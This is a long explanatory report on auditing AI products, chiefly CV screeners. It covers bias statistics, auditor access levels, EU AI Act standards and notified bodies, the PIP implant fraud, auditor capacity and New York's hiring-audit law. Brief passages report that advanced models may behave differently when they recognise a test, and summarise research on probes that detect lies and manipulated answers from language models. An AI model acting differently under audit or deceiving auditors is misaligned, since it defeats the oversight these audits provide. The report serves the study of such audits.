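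This test can miss indirect bias. A tool that penalises long career breaks may reject more older applicants even if it does not use age. The auditor should therefore also compare the proportions of older and younger real applicants that the tool shortlists, as in this invented example.

| Sample | Under fifty, shortlisted | Over fifty, shortlisted | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
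| 600 applicants | 100 of 500 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 6 points | −1.7 to 13.7 points |
| 6,000 applicants | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 6 points | 3.6 to 8.4 points |

The interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants. The smaller sample is compatible with no gap but also with a gap of 13 points, so an auditor that reported "no significant difference" would be accurate but would mislead the reader. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with an unlimited number of younger applicants, the margin would shrink only from 7.7 to 6.8 points.

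The larger sample shows that the gap is real but not why it exists. Older applicants might have applied for jobs that suited them less well. The auditor can check this by comparing people with similar qualifications. It should also decide in advance which groups to compare, because if it makes twenty comparisons, about one will look significant by chance even if the tool is fair.

### What the auditor may see

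All these tests use only the tool's outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this black-box access from three deeper kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it might reveal about the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any CV the auditor submits | Whether a different graduation year changes the decision |
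| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | How close a rejected CV came to the cut-off |
| White-box | The whole model, including the ability to retrain it | Whether the model works out an applicant's age from other details |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, the vendor's own test results | Which faults the vendor already knew about |

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for an audit, partly because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Ordinary tests can easily miss rare failures. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. Outputs also reveal little about causes. If a filter corrects a biased model's results before anyone sees them, a black-box auditor can't examine the model and the filter separately. A vendor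 that knows the test cases can adjust the tool to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide where to look. If the vendor's own tests covered sex and ethnicity thoroughly, the auditor can concentrate on age. If a few young recruiters labelled all the training CVs, that suggests which biases to test for. Help from the vendor's engineers can also save weeks of work.

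Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a middle position, with black-box access as the necessary minimum. They say it works for any type of model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. This last advantage depends on the system treating the auditor like any other user. A dishonest vendor can prevent that, and advanced models that recognise tests may not behave the same way during an audit.

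Much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' paper comes from image classifiers and large language models, so their case is stronger for a CV screener built on a language model than for one that adds up points for ten listed qualifications. The argument for access to documents and data applies to both kinds of screener. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for interpreting a model's internal workings were imperfect.

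Under Annex VII, a notified body first gets access to documents and data. It can get access to the model itself only by making a reasoned request after exhausting all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance. This protects vendors from unnecessary demands but leaves room for dispute over when other methods have failed.

### How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what deeper access adds. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, in place of an auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood for computing power. The lowest level of access covered only the model's final answer. Higher levels added its raw scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of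 its calculation. They repeated each combination 64 times.

The researchers tested the probe on three tasks. The first was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers. The second was to detect manipulation in 1,500 similar classifiers, where a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies in the answers of four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For the second and third tasks, the score was how often the probe ranked a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

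| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data or a larger probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 | More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough; a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | More queries helped up to about 100 per model; a larger probe rarely helped |
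| Lies | The first visible hidden layer added 0.13 on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less | More data helped most when the probe could see no hidden layers |

The result for group gaps is unsurprising, because the gap is a difference between average outputs and can be calculated from the outputs alone. An auditor comparing selection rates should therefore ask for more applicants before it asks for the model's internals. The final prediction alone was useless for detecting manipulated answers, however many queries the probe made. An auditor could use this result to justify a request for model access under Annex VII. It might also avoid the problem by running a copy of the tool on its own computers, where the vendor could not substitute answers.

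Extra data did not fully replace access in the lie-detection task. The probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer.

These probes were tested on the same type of lie they were trained on. On unfamiliar types, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type, in which a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probe did slightly worse with access to hidden layers than with word probabilities alone. More training data also reduced scores on unfamiliar lies at every level of hidden-layer access, by about 0.02 on average. The researchers suspect that the probe became too specialised in the lies it was trained on. An auditor with excellent access could therefore be confidently wrong about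 a kind of deception it had not anticipated.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing together for each type of audit. Their exact numbers would not transfer to a CV screener, because their classifiers had only five inputs and used synthetic data. The researchers also knew the right answers when they trained the probes, which a real auditor seldom does. They did not test the value of training data or internal documents, so their results neither support nor weaken Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access.

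### Protecting trade secrets

Vendors have legitimate reasons to limit access. A competitor could copy a leaked model, and criminals could misuse a powerful one. The CV screener's training data also contain real people's work histories. Limiting auditors to black-box access does not remove these risks, since Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary queries can be used to extract training data and copy models' abilities.

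Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. The auditor can run its analyses through a remote interface while the model stays on the vendor's servers, an arrangement they call de facto white-box access. In one version, the auditor develops its tests on a mock model and data, then submits them to run on the real model and data. Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room on the vendor's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can add confidentiality duties and penalties, as in financial auditing.

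None of these measures is perfect. An auditor that collects enough intermediate results may be able to reconstruct the model, and designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which a vendor can object to a specific request and someone else decides. They also argue that these measures could make auditors no riskier than the vendor's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. For a CV screener, a remote interface for the model and a secure room for the data would probably answer most objections.

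Auditing is harder when the vendor has built its screener on another company's language model. The vendor may have only black-box access to that model, and can't give the auditor more. Unless the law also requires the model's developer to cooperate, the auditor has to rely on outputs and whatever documents the developer has supplied.

### Missing standards

An auditor can measure a six-point gap precisely and still not know whether the tool should pass, because the AI Act's requirements are general. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, but in October 2026 only the one on quality management, EN 18286, was in place. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU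 AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. If a vendor follows the standard, its internal procedures are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act. The standard applies to every sector and does not specify how accurate or fair a CV screener must be.

The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the full set of standards. According to Longterm Wiki, the missing standards cover subjects including risk management, datasets, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. prEN 18285 is also missing. It would set out the stages of a conformity assessment and the evidence needed for each requirement, and VDE, a German technical association, expects it to make notified bodies' assessments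 more consistent. Until these standards exist, an auditor can at least publish its thresholds and the reasons for them before it sees any results.

The standards bodies' choices will affect people who have no part in drafting the standards, such as job applicants. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

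Vendors may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of December 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue such certificates. The certificate is evidence that the vendor has a system for managing its AI work and improving it. It is not definite evidence about a particular product, so a vendor could hold one and still sell a biased CV screener. It also creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, which is why Europe developed its own standard.

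### A trial self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to certify an AI system without harmonised standards. The system recognises emotions in viewers' faces for an art installation, whose film changes in response to those emotions. They used a catalogue by the German research organisation Fraunhofer with questions on six aspects of trustworthiness, but had time to assess only reliability and fairness.

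The starting version, a reconstruction of the original model, chose the correct emotion out of four about 54% of the time. Technical tests showed that its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% expected from a random guess, a weakness that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. The images also carried no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could have checked the model's fairness. The researchers rebuilt the model, added images and used software to label the people in them by group. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, although the two versions were tested on different images. The researchers concluded that the new version met the catalogue's requirements for both aspects.

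An independent auditor might not have accepted the results that the researchers did. Accuracy was at least 68% for every age group up to 69 but only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers accepted this because they found no more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They also accepted a gap of nearly eight percentage points between ethnic groups, without a standard to measure it against. If the 79% is an average over all test images, the new model is also overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time.

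Autischer and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and state that completing the exercise does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. Their trial shows that a structured self-assessment can uncover serious faults and lead a developer to fix them. It also shows how much the result depends on who chooses the scope and the pass mark, even when the developer is candid and has nothing to sell.

### When the product changes after its audit

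An audit covers one version of a product, but a CV screener may change every month. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a CV screener for entry-level shop jobs. The table adds the tests that an auditor would sensibly repeat.

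| Change | Is a new assessment likely? | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The employer also uses it to rank staff for promotion and adds video analysis | Yes, unless the original assessment covered this | Almost everything |
| The employer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear | Accuracy and group gaps for the new jobs |
| The employer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Not if the vendor planned for this and results stay within set limits | Accuracy and group gaps |
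| The employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, although no code has changed | Group gaps at the new cut-off |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Probably, unless the original assessment foresaw it | All technical tests |

A new assessment can reuse some of the earlier work. CERRE points to the Commission's guidance on product law, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests of aspects that a modification does not affect. If a vendor changes only the tool's language model, the auditor can probably rely on its earlier review of how the vendor handles complaints. But if the old model passed 300 tests, those results provide little evidence about how the new one will perform.

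The exception for planned changes gives vendors a reason to describe their plans as broadly as possible. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because it determines who pays for later reassessments. An auditor should accept a plan only if it contains measurable limits. For example, the vendor might be free to retrain the tool as long as the gap in selection rates between age groups stays below three percentage points on a fixed test. If those rates are around 20%, the test would need about 1,400 CVs from each group just to bring the margin of error down to three points. The auditor should keep those CVs secret, or the vendor could tune each new version to pass.

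An update to one AI product can affect another that nobody has changed. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update improves the first system's estimates for elderly patients. The second system may then perform worse, because its developer validated it with the old estimates. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so the Act might not require a new assessment of either. The same could happen to a CV screener that depends on another company's software to read the CVs.

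Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to reassess the system or supplement its certificate. The body also carries out periodic audits and can test the system again. A provider that uses internal control decides for itself whether a change is substantial. If a legislator made audits mandatory for CV screeners but kept this rule, each vendor could decide when its own product needed a new audit.

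## Accrediting auditors and building enough capacity

Someone has to decide who is qualified to audit AI products. Lax entry rules let in assessors who miss or ignore faults, while strict rules can leave too few assessors for the products that need them. Europe has had both problems with medical devices, and the AI Act relies on much the same system.

### From testing company to notified body

A testing company that wants to assess AI products usually starts with its national accreditation body, which checks whether the company is competent and impartial. The company then applies to a notifying authority in the member state where it is based. If satisfied, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. If nobody objects, the company may start work as a notified body. The Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list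 (European Commission, *Article 35*).

Accreditation is the normal route but is not compulsory. Under the Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object to an applicant with an accreditation certificate. An applicant without one must supply other evidence of its competence, and they then have two months to object. Two weeks is too short to re-examine a testing company, so in practice the other countries trust the accreditation body.

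Accreditation also requires choosing a standard. Jacobs and colleagues report that the association of European accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, which is for bodies that certify products, for assessments under Annex VII. A standard for auditors of management systems would not be enough, because Annex VII also covers the product's technical documentation. The recommendation isn't binding, but it makes companies less likely to seek out the country with the easiest test.

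Member states have been slow to designate the authorities. This was one of their first tasks after the Act entered into force in August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Delays at national level were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Germany plans to reuse the authorities that already notify assessors of products such as medical devices and radio equipment, according to *Notification* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, which does this job for radio equipment. Reusing them saves time, but their officials may know little about machine learning.

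### What a notified body must have

Article 31 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 31*, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. Many of the British assurance firms that offer to fix the problems they find would have to give up part of their business to qualify.

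A notified body must also protect its clients' secrets, carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability, and keep up with European standards. The staffing rule is probably the hardest to meet. The body needs permanent access to enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the Act's requirements. It can subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees, but the subcontractor must also meet the requirements of Article 31, and the body remains fully responsible. A certification company can therefore hire a university laboratory for the difficult part of an assessment only if its own staff can judge the laboratory's work.

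A body's designation covers only certain types of AI. The European Union added a list of codes for these types in July 2026. To assess software that looks for strokes in brain scans, a body would presumably need the codes for medical devices and for machine-learning systems that process images. Generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents have separate codes.

The list has three codes for biometric systems but none for recruitment, credit or education, because no notified body currently assesses those uses. If the Commission decided to send CV screeners to notified bodies, it would need to add a code, and each interested body would have to apply to extend its designation. The Commission can change the list by delegated act, so the legal obstacle is small, but the delay could be considerable. Legislators should allow for it when setting a deadline.

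### Shortcuts for existing bodies

The Digital Omnibus tries to speed up approval under the AI Act for organisations that already assess products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical-device law. They can submit a single application and undergo one assessment for both the AI Act and the sector's law, if the sector's law offers such a procedure. An organisation that covers several of these sectors needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

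The amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act allows existing bodies to begin assessing AI before they are designated under the Act, if the authorities have already checked their independence, freedom from conflicts of interest, competence and staffing against the relevant parts of Article 31. These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

The interim power may expire before any manufacturer has to use it. The preamble says that it lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in late January 2028, six months before the high-risk rules for these products take effect on 2 August 2028. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body with a pending application could argue that it may carry on. The Commission should settle this before manufacturers sign contracts with assessors.

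The condition is also awkward because an authority that approved a company to inspect lifts ten years ago had no reason to ask whether its staff understood training data. Few bodies will benefit from the shortcut if authorities read the condition strictly, but a loose reading will admit assessors whose knowledge of AI nobody has tested.

### The first accreditations

In March 2026, two large certification companies announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited them for biometric AI. The German company DEKRA (2026) announced first, on 10 March, and the British company BSI (2026) followed two weeks later with what it called a temporary accreditation. Both accreditations cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the three biometric types on the EU's list.

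DEKRA described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems, which claims more than accreditation establishes. Accreditation attests that a company is competent, but its certificates count under the AI Act only if a member state has designated it. Neither company announced a designation. A vendor that wants a valid certificate should check that its assessor is on the Commission's list rather than rely on a press release.

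Probably very few bodies have completed the process, though the exact number is hard to establish. Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device notified bodies, expected that designation procedures could not begin until the EU and the member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. DEKRA and BSI were preparing for an August 2026 deadline, which the EU has since moved to December 2027. Their market may then shrink again, because providers of biometric systems can assess themselves once the missing standards exist. Other companies may reasonably wait before investing in a team of AI assessors.

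### What happened with medical devices

The EU adopted its current Medical Device Regulation in 2017, with stricter requirements for devices and for the notified bodies that assess them. All existing bodies had to apply again. The first was designated in January 2019, more than a year after applications opened. Only about 20 had been designated when the regulation took effect in May 2021, even though the pandemic had delayed that date by a year.

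Manufacturers with certificates under the old law had until May 2024 to replace them. By October 2022, they had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 new certificates, according to the Commission. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months, so many manufacturers could not get one in time even if they applied immediately. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. It also postponed the parallel rules for diagnostic tests more than once.

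The number of notified bodies has since grown to around 50, but the rules are still changing. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) mentions new procedural requirements for notified bodies and a late-2025 Commission proposal to simplify the rules.

If AI designations begin in early 2027 and take as long as the first one for medical devices, the first new bodies will be ready in spring 2028. That would leave a few months to assess every AI medical device before the August deadline. Team-NB expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches and adds that missing standards complicate each assessment. Its members have an interest in this argument because they want an easier designation procedure, and Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that they also asked for compensation for their rising costs. But they have been through designation before, and the medical-device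 figures support their argument.

Manufacturers contributed to the delays, along with the shortage of assessors. Some applied late, and Team-NB points out that incomplete applications need extra rounds of review. AI vendors have even less experience of conformity assessment than medical device makers, so a regulator could save many auditor-days by publishing a sample application early.

### How many auditors would be enough

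Nobody has a reliable count of high-risk AI products in Europe, so an estimate of the auditors needed can only show how the answer depends on the assumptions. The number of auditors needed is the total auditor-days of work a year divided by the days a year each auditor can spend on audits. Suppose a law covers 10,000 products and requires an annual audit of each, which takes 20 auditor-days. The audits would take 200,000 auditor-days a year. If each auditor spends 120 days a year on audits, and the rest on training, travel, administration and holidays, the law would require about 1,670 auditors.

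| Change from the first case | Audits a year | Days per audit | Audit days per auditor | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20 | 120 | 1,670 |
| Mostly a check of documents | 10,000 | 10 | 120 | 830 |
| Extensive testing | 10,000 | 40 | 120 | 3,330 |
| More time spent on training and travel | 10,000 | 20 | 80 | 2,500 |
| An audit every three years | 3,330 | 20 | 120 | 560 |
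| Law covers 1,000 products | 1,000 | 20 | 120 | 170 |
| Law covers 50,000 products | 50,000 | 20 | 120 | 8,330 |

The legislator controls the scope of the law and the frequency of audits, the two choices that matter most for capacity. Price is a useful check on the length of an audit. At €1,000 a day, the €10,000 in the earlier examples would pay for only ten days, which is little time for interviews, a review of training data and thousands of test CVs.

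The start of the regime is harder than the later years, because every product needs its first audit while the profession is still small. Suppose the regime starts with 300 qualified auditors and their number grows by 30% a year. Each can complete six first audits a year, so they complete 1,800 in the first year and 2,340 in the second, and finish all 10,000 after about 3.7 years. If each audited product then needs four days of follow-up every year, finishing the first audits takes about 4.3 years.

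Without follow-up, doubling the growth rate to 60% would shorten the queue from 3.7 years to 3.1. Starting with 600 auditors would shorten it to 2.3. Training people before the duty begins therefore helps more than expanding quickly afterwards. A regulator can also introduce the duty in stages, starting with the products that could do the most harm. If all vendors have the same deadline, only those that applied early or paid more will be audited in time.

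### The breast-implant fraud

When assessors are scarce, a government may be tempted to accept weaker ones. A weak check missed a substitution by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

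PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Under the EU directive then in force, TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system and design documents, and inspect it periodically to check that it was applying the approved system. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

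Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. Her case reached the EU Court of Justice as *Schmitt* (C-219/15). In February 2017, the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies' work under the directive was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when a negligent body had to compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

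The French courts took longer and contradicted one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Further appeals followed. TÜV has maintained that it followed the rules and was itself a victim of the fraud.

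In 2013, without waiting for the courts, the European Commission tightened the rules for designating notified bodies and recommended unannounced audits. The Medical Device Regulation then required an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of devices. For the riskiest devices, the assessor must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer buys matches the number of devices it makes. This check would probably have exposed PIP, which could not have bought enough of the approved gel for all its implants.

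Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows the notified body to repeat tests, but does not require unannounced visits. An AI vendor could imitate PIP by showing the auditor one version of its software and selling another. The quantity check has a close equivalent for software. If a vendor of a CV screener billed its customers for two million applications last year and the logs of the audited version contain only 1.4 million, some other version may have scored the rest. A legislator could require this comparison and surprise tests on customers' installations at little cost.

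### Making auditors pay for their mistakes

The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but does not specify when they are liable. National law would presumably decide, as it did for PIP, but an AI case might be harder for the victim. Schmitt was a patient, whom the medical-device directive clearly meant to protect. The user of a CV screener is the employer, so a rejected applicant would have to persuade a court that the assessment was also meant to benefit applicants. The AI Act's stated aim of protecting fundamental rights would help, but the outcome is uncertain. Legislators who want applicants to have a claim should write it into the law.

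Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when the regulator rarely re-checks its work. It also raises the price of audits. If one audit in 200 ends in a claim of €500,000, insurance must cost at least €2,500 per audit, or an eighth of a €20,000 fee. A product that harms many people at once is a larger problem. In a separate 2017 case, a Toulon court ordered TÜV to make provisional payments of €3,000 to each of 20,000 women. The €60 million total equals the fees from 3,000 audits at €20,000 each. A small firm could not pay that, and its insurer might refuse to cover the risk.

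Germany caps the liability of those who audit company accounts, with exceptions for deliberate breaches. A similar cap seems sensible for AI auditors. An auditor that made an honest mistake would owe damages only up to a limit it could insure, but it would owe the full amount if it had ignored clear evidence of a fault. When the cap applied, victims would bear any loss above it unless they could recover the rest from the vendor, which is a good reason to keep the vendor liable even after its product passes an audit.

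### Qualifying people and inspecting firms

Accreditation applies to organisations, but individuals carry out the audits. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced a certificate in AI auditing in 2025, and other associations offer courses and examinations in AI governance. Such certificates help new firms recruit and help clients compare auditors. They are little evidence of honesty, since Gujarat's certified pollution auditors invented their readings. A personal licence that a regulator can withdraw would do more to keep auditors honest, because an auditor who gave in to an employer's pressure to soften a report could lose it.

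ISO/IEC 42006 sets AI-specific requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. It should make certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 more consistent, and it gives firms a way to build a team before there is much demand for product audits. But Jacobs and colleagues note that accreditation under the general standard does not show that a body can assess technical systems. A firm that meets ISO/IEC 42006 may be good at judging how a vendor organises its AI work but unable to test the vendor's CV screener.

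Somebody also has to inspect the auditors after they enter the market. One cheap method is for audit firms to inspect each other, since they already have the expertise. America's large accounting firms did this for years. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte completed a review of Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean report. Firms that review each other have a reason to be lenient. For auditors of public companies, Congress replaced peer review with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

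Peer inspection works better between authorities that don't compete for clients. Under the Medical Device Regulation, experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority in inspecting a candidate before designating it. The AI Act has no such joint inspection, but other member states can object to a designation based on the documents, and the Commission can investigate a body if it has reason to doubt the body's competence. A national authority that suspects a failing must also investigate, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation and order the body to cancel certificates it should not have issued. Joint inspections of the first few AI assessors would cost little and would help inexperienced authorities learn what to look for.

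### The risk of a few large firms

Most of these safeguards cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Suppose that a permanent team of AI specialists, accreditation and insurance cost €700,000 a year. A firm that does 350 audits a year would have to charge €2,000 per audit to cover these costs, while a firm that does 35 would have to charge €20,000. As one would expect, the first two companies to announce accreditation already had large certification businesses. The stricter rules for medical devices after the PIP scandal had a similar effect. The number of notified bodies fell from roughly 80 before the rules took effect to fewer than 60 a few years later.

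When a market has only a few large auditors, they can afford good specialists and have reputations to protect, but they can also become too important to punish. Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002, which left four large accounting firms. When American prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled with it in 2005 instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another large firm.

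The AI Act's rules for a notified body that stops work show how this could happen with AI. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months if another body takes responsibility for them and fully reassesses the products in that time. In the example with 10,000 products and 1,670 auditors, if one body with 40% of both closed its AI business, the others would have to reassess 4,000 products, which would take 80,000 auditor-days. Their 1,000 auditors have only 90,000 days available in nine months, so almost all their other work would stop unless they could quickly hire the departing body's staff. To avoid this disruption, a regulator might well tolerate poor audits for longer than it should.

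The codes for types of AI can keep the market open without lowering standards. A small firm can seek designation for emotion recognition alone and needs specialists only in that field. Governments could also pay for shared test data and computing, which would otherwise be a fixed cost for every firm. A regulator that assigns auditors at random can limit each firm's share of products so that the others can take over its work.

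## Enforcing the duty: results from New York and the Digital Services Act

Two laws already require independent audits of algorithmic systems. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023. Both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. They differ in who decides which companies need an audit and what a company must do after a bad result.

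### What New York requires

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies in New York City may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about that audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The department enforces this law.

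The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the result. In early practice, though, some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent, and some auditors also sold their clients advice on fixing problems.

The audit covers bias by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a poor result has complied and may keep using the tool.

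### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In this invented example, a tool has screened 1,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 142 | 28.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 118 | 23.6% | 0.83 |
| White | 600 | 168 | 28% | 1.00 |
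| Black | 400 | 92 | 23% | 0.82 |
| White men | 300 | 90 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 78 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black men | 200 | 52 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.67 |

American regulators often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Here the ratios for sex and for race are both above 0.8, and only the combined categories show how badly Black women do. Local Law 144 requires the combined figures but does not mention the four-fifths rule.

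Some tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

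An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to avoid unreliable figures for tiny groups. But because the threshold is a percentage, an audit of a million applications could omit a group of 19,000 people, which is more than enough for a precise estimate.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A tool is covered if the employer gives its score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, the same software is probably not covered. The employer also provides the description of how its recruiters use the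 scores.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers used this freedom. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a keen job seeker might. The searches and follow-up emails to the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

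The study found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but an outsider cannot tell which of them broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the report somewhere obscure, or commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Only some of these would be breaches. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

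The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results might differ for retail or warehouse employers. The problem of interpretation would be the same, because it comes from the law's definition.

### What the published audits contain

The 18 reports included duplicates. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The published audits may not be typical, however. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

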